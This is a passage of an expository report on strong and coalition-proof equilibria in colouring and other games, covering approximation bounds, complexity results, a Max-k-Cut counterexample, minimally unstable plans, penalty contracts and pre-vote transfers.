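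Apt and colleagues define a game's transition value as the k for which it has a k-strong equilibrium but no (k + 1)-strong one. The ten-player game has a transition value of 2. They also found an eight-player game with a transition value of 4, and left open which other values are possible.

The eight-player game would have a strong equilibrium if one new colour were available to every player. Everyone choosing that colour would be a strong equilibrium, since each player would match all their neighbours.

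### Requiring payoffs to more than double

If links can differ in value, a game may have no equilibrium that survives even deviations by pairs. Suppose A, B and C are all linked to each other. A can choose red or green, B can choose red or blue, and C can choose blue or green. When two of them choose the same colour, each gains 1. Each also has a neighbour with a fixed colour, red for A, blue for B and green for C, and matching that neighbour is worth 0.618.

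If A and B are red and C is green, B earns 1 and C earns 0.618. B and C can switch to blue together, which raises B's payoff to 1.618 and C's to 1. C and A can then gain in the same way by switching to green, then A and B by switching to red, and the cycle repeats. In each of the eight possible outcomes, one or two players can increase their payoffs by a factor of at least about 1.618.

An α-approximate k-strong equilibrium is one that coalitions of up to k players leave only for gains above a factor of α. Rahn and Schäfer use a game on a network with one cycle to prove that, for any k of 2 or more, such an equilibrium may not exist when α is below the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2.

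Their proof that one always exists if α is at least 2 relies on payoffs never being negative. Let I be the total that a coalition's members earn from each other, E what they earn from outsiders, and P what they earn from their individual preferences. Outsiders also earn E from the members, so the part of total welfare that the coalition can change is I + 2E + P. Let I′, E′ and P′ be the corresponding amounts after the move. If every member's payoff more than doubles, then

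$$I' + 2E' + P' \;\ge\; I' + E' + P' \;>\; 2(I + E + P) \;\ge\; I + 2E + P.$$

Every move therefore raises total welfare, so the moves must stop.

For every α below 2, Rahn and Schäfer construct a game in which coalitions can keep moving in a cycle. Such a game might still have an equilibrium that the cycle does not reach, so their results leave open whether an equilibrium always exists for α between 1.618 and 2.

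### Checking and finding equilibria

Rahn and Schäfer also determine how hard it is to check and find equilibria in colouring games whose links can differ in value:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does an outcome withstand coalitions of up to k players, for a fixed k? | efficient |
| The same, if k is part of the input? | co-NP-complete |
| Does an outcome withstand coalitions of every size? | efficient |
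| Does a game have a k-strong equilibrium, for a fixed k of 2 or more? | NP-complete |
| Does a game have a strong equilibrium? | NP-complete, but efficient if the network has no cycles |

Limiting the coalition size makes checking harder, although a computer can try every coalition when k is small and fixed. If there is no size limit, it can take one colour at a time, assume that everyone who could switch to it does so, and repeatedly remove anyone who would not gain. Removing a player never helps the others, so any players left at the end form a profitable coalition. If nobody is left for any colour, no such coalition exists.

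When coalitions are limited to k players, the coalition this method finds may be too large, and finding a smaller one can be very hard. Suppose each player earns k − 2, and would earn 1 for each neighbour who joins them in switching to a new colour. A coalition of up to k players can then gain only if it has k players who are all linked to each other. Finding such a group in a network is a standard NP-complete problem.

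Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2008 that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even in symmetric two-player games.

### Optimal colourings in Max-k-Cut games

In Max-k-Cut games, each player chooses one of k colours and earns 1 for each neighbour with a different colour. This report uses c for the number of colours, because k is the coalition size. A colouring is optimal if it has the fewest possible conflicts, which are links whose two ends have the same colour.

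With three or more colours and links of different weights, four players can sometimes all gain by deviating together from an optimum. When all links have equal weight, no coalition of up to seven players can do this, and researchers had conjectured that no larger coalition can either.

The counterexample in *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games*, from October 2026, covers every c of 3 or more. Its author, Hritiz Gogoi, developed it in dialogue with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. For three colours, the network has 91 players and 2,055 links. The coalition has sixteen members in four groups of four:

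| Group | Colour before | Colour after | Each member's payoff before | Each member's payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 13 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 12 | 13 |

The other 75 players form three sets of 25, and each player is linked to everyone in the other two sets. Any colouring that does not give each set its own colour has at least 25 conflicts. The original colouring has only 24, so a better one would also have to give each set its own colour. Gogoi then shows by counting that no choice of colours for the sixteen members gives fewer than 24 conflicts.

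Before the move, coalition members have 16 conflicts with each other and 8 with outsiders. After it, they have none with each other and 24 with outsiders. The members gain 16 in total and the outsiders lose 16, so the new colouring is also optimal.

This exchange follows from a general rule. When a coalition changes colours, the number of links between different colours rises by the members' total gain minus the number of conflicts they remove among themselves. This number cannot rise at an optimum, so a coalition can gain only if it removes at least one internal conflict per member. That is impossible if every player has at most 2c − 1 neighbours, because each player in an optimal colouring then conflicts with at most one neighbour, so a coalition has at most half as many internal conflicts as members.

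Together with the earlier results, the example shows that the smallest coalition that can upset an optimum has between 8 and 16 members. It is still unknown whether every game with links of equal weight has a strong equilibrium, and whether it always has one that is also optimal. The example settles neither question, because another optimal colouring of the same network might be stable.

### Minimising the incentive to deviate

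When no strong equilibrium exists, the players could settle for the least unstable plan, which minimises the largest average gain per member that any coalition can get by deviating. Such a plan always exists if, as Liu and colleagues assume, players can correlate their strategies, coalitions decide whether to deviate before they receive recommendations, and members can share their gains. By contrast, a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist in games with three players, even with correlated strategies.

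Finding a nearly optimal plan is NP-hard in general, even if only single players can deviate. Liu and colleagues' main theorem relates this difficulty to the treewidth of a network that links two players whenever their actions both affect some player's payoff. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. They give an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the treewidth, and they show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth.

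Suppose 20 players stand in a line, each with three actions, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their immediate neighbours. The treewidth is 2, so the algorithm can work with groups of three players, each with 27 combinations of actions, rather than the roughly 3.5 billion combinations in the whole game. The running time also grows in proportion to the number of coalitions considered. Twenty players can form 210 coalitions of one or two members, and more than a million if coalitions can be any size.

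One test of the approach used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. Four standard learning algorithms converged to mutual defection, with a total payoff of 0.4. The least unstable plan tosses a fair coin to decide which player defects while the other cooperates, for a total of 1.0 out of a possible 1.2. This plan is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 0.1 on average by always defecting. Both players could also gain 0.1 each on average by switching together to mutual cooperation.

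In randomly generated games, the standard algorithms' outcomes left pairs a larger incentive to deviate as the number of players grew.

If members could not share their gains, a coalition's incentive would depend on the member who gains least. That version of the problem is NP-hard to approximate even in small games.

### Contracts that penalise defection

Players who can sign binding contracts may be able to create a strong equilibrium. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, proposes that each player agree in advance to give up some payoff if they defect. No other player receives the penalty. The scheme requires an outside party who can collect or destroy it.

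In one example, two suspects each face one year in prison if neither confesses and five years if both do. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing always saves a suspect one or five years, so both confess. If they first sign a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses, staying silent is always better. Both then serve one year, and neither serves the extra six.

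The main theorem covers games with any number of players in which every pair faces a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the others do. When each player has two strategies, a penalty slightly larger than the most a player could gain by defecting alone makes joint cooperation the only Nash equilibrium and also a strong equilibrium. If two or more players defect together, each is worse off even before the penalty, because each pair prefers joint cooperation to joint defection and the others' defections only lower their payoffs further. The result also holds if players have more than two levels of cooperation, and if outside restrictions later remove some of their most cooperative options.

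Without the assumption about pairs, such a small penalty can fail. Fligler gives a three-player game in which everyone gets 8 if all cooperate. The formula sets a penalty of 2, which makes full cooperation the only Nash equilibrium, but two players who defect together still get 9 each after the penalty, while the third gets 1. The game therefore has no 2-strong equilibrium. A penalty of 4 would deter the pair, since each defector would then get only 7.

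Paying the penalty to another player instead can create a new incentive to deviate. In another of Fligler's examples, three players get 7, 7 and 11 if all cooperate, and 16, 5 and 3 if only player 1 defects. Suppose player 1 must pay 10 to player 2 after defecting. Player 1 would then keep 6, which is less than 7, and so would not defect alone. But player 2 would have 15 and could return 2 to player 1, leaving them with 8 and 13. The payment does not deter the pair because it stays within the coalition. If the 10 were destroyed, they would have only 11 between them, compared with 14 from cooperating.

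### Transfers before a vote

Contracts that pay other players can still work if everyone has a veto. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) studies a group that votes on several alternatives. An alternative wins only if everyone ranks it first; otherwise a default takes effect. Before voting, members can promise each other payments that depend on which alternative wins.

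In an example with five people, the default has a total value of 13 and the alternative a total value of 17:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Alternative | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Payment received | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Alternative after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Without payments, the default wins, and the ratio is 17/13, or about 1.31. Person 5 can secure the alternative by paying the three people who would lose from it enough to cover their losses. Anyone paid less would prefer the default and veto the alternative.

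Kavner proves that this voting rule always has a strong equilibrium that everyone is willing to join. Every such equilibrium has the highest possible total value, so the ratio is 1. With n people and m alternatives, an algorithm finds one in time proportional to nm. For other voting rules, the paper gives only necessary conditions for a coalition to gain.

The theorem defines a deviation differently from the k-strong price of anarchy. A coalition can deviate if one member gains and none loses, which makes stability harder to achieve. But after the coalition changes its payments, outsiders vote again according to their true preferences instead of keeping their strategies fixed. Kavner shows that if outsiders could not respond this way, an equilibrium might not exist even in very simple cases.

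Applying the method to the games in earlier sections would mean treating every joint outcome as a separate alternative, and the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of players.
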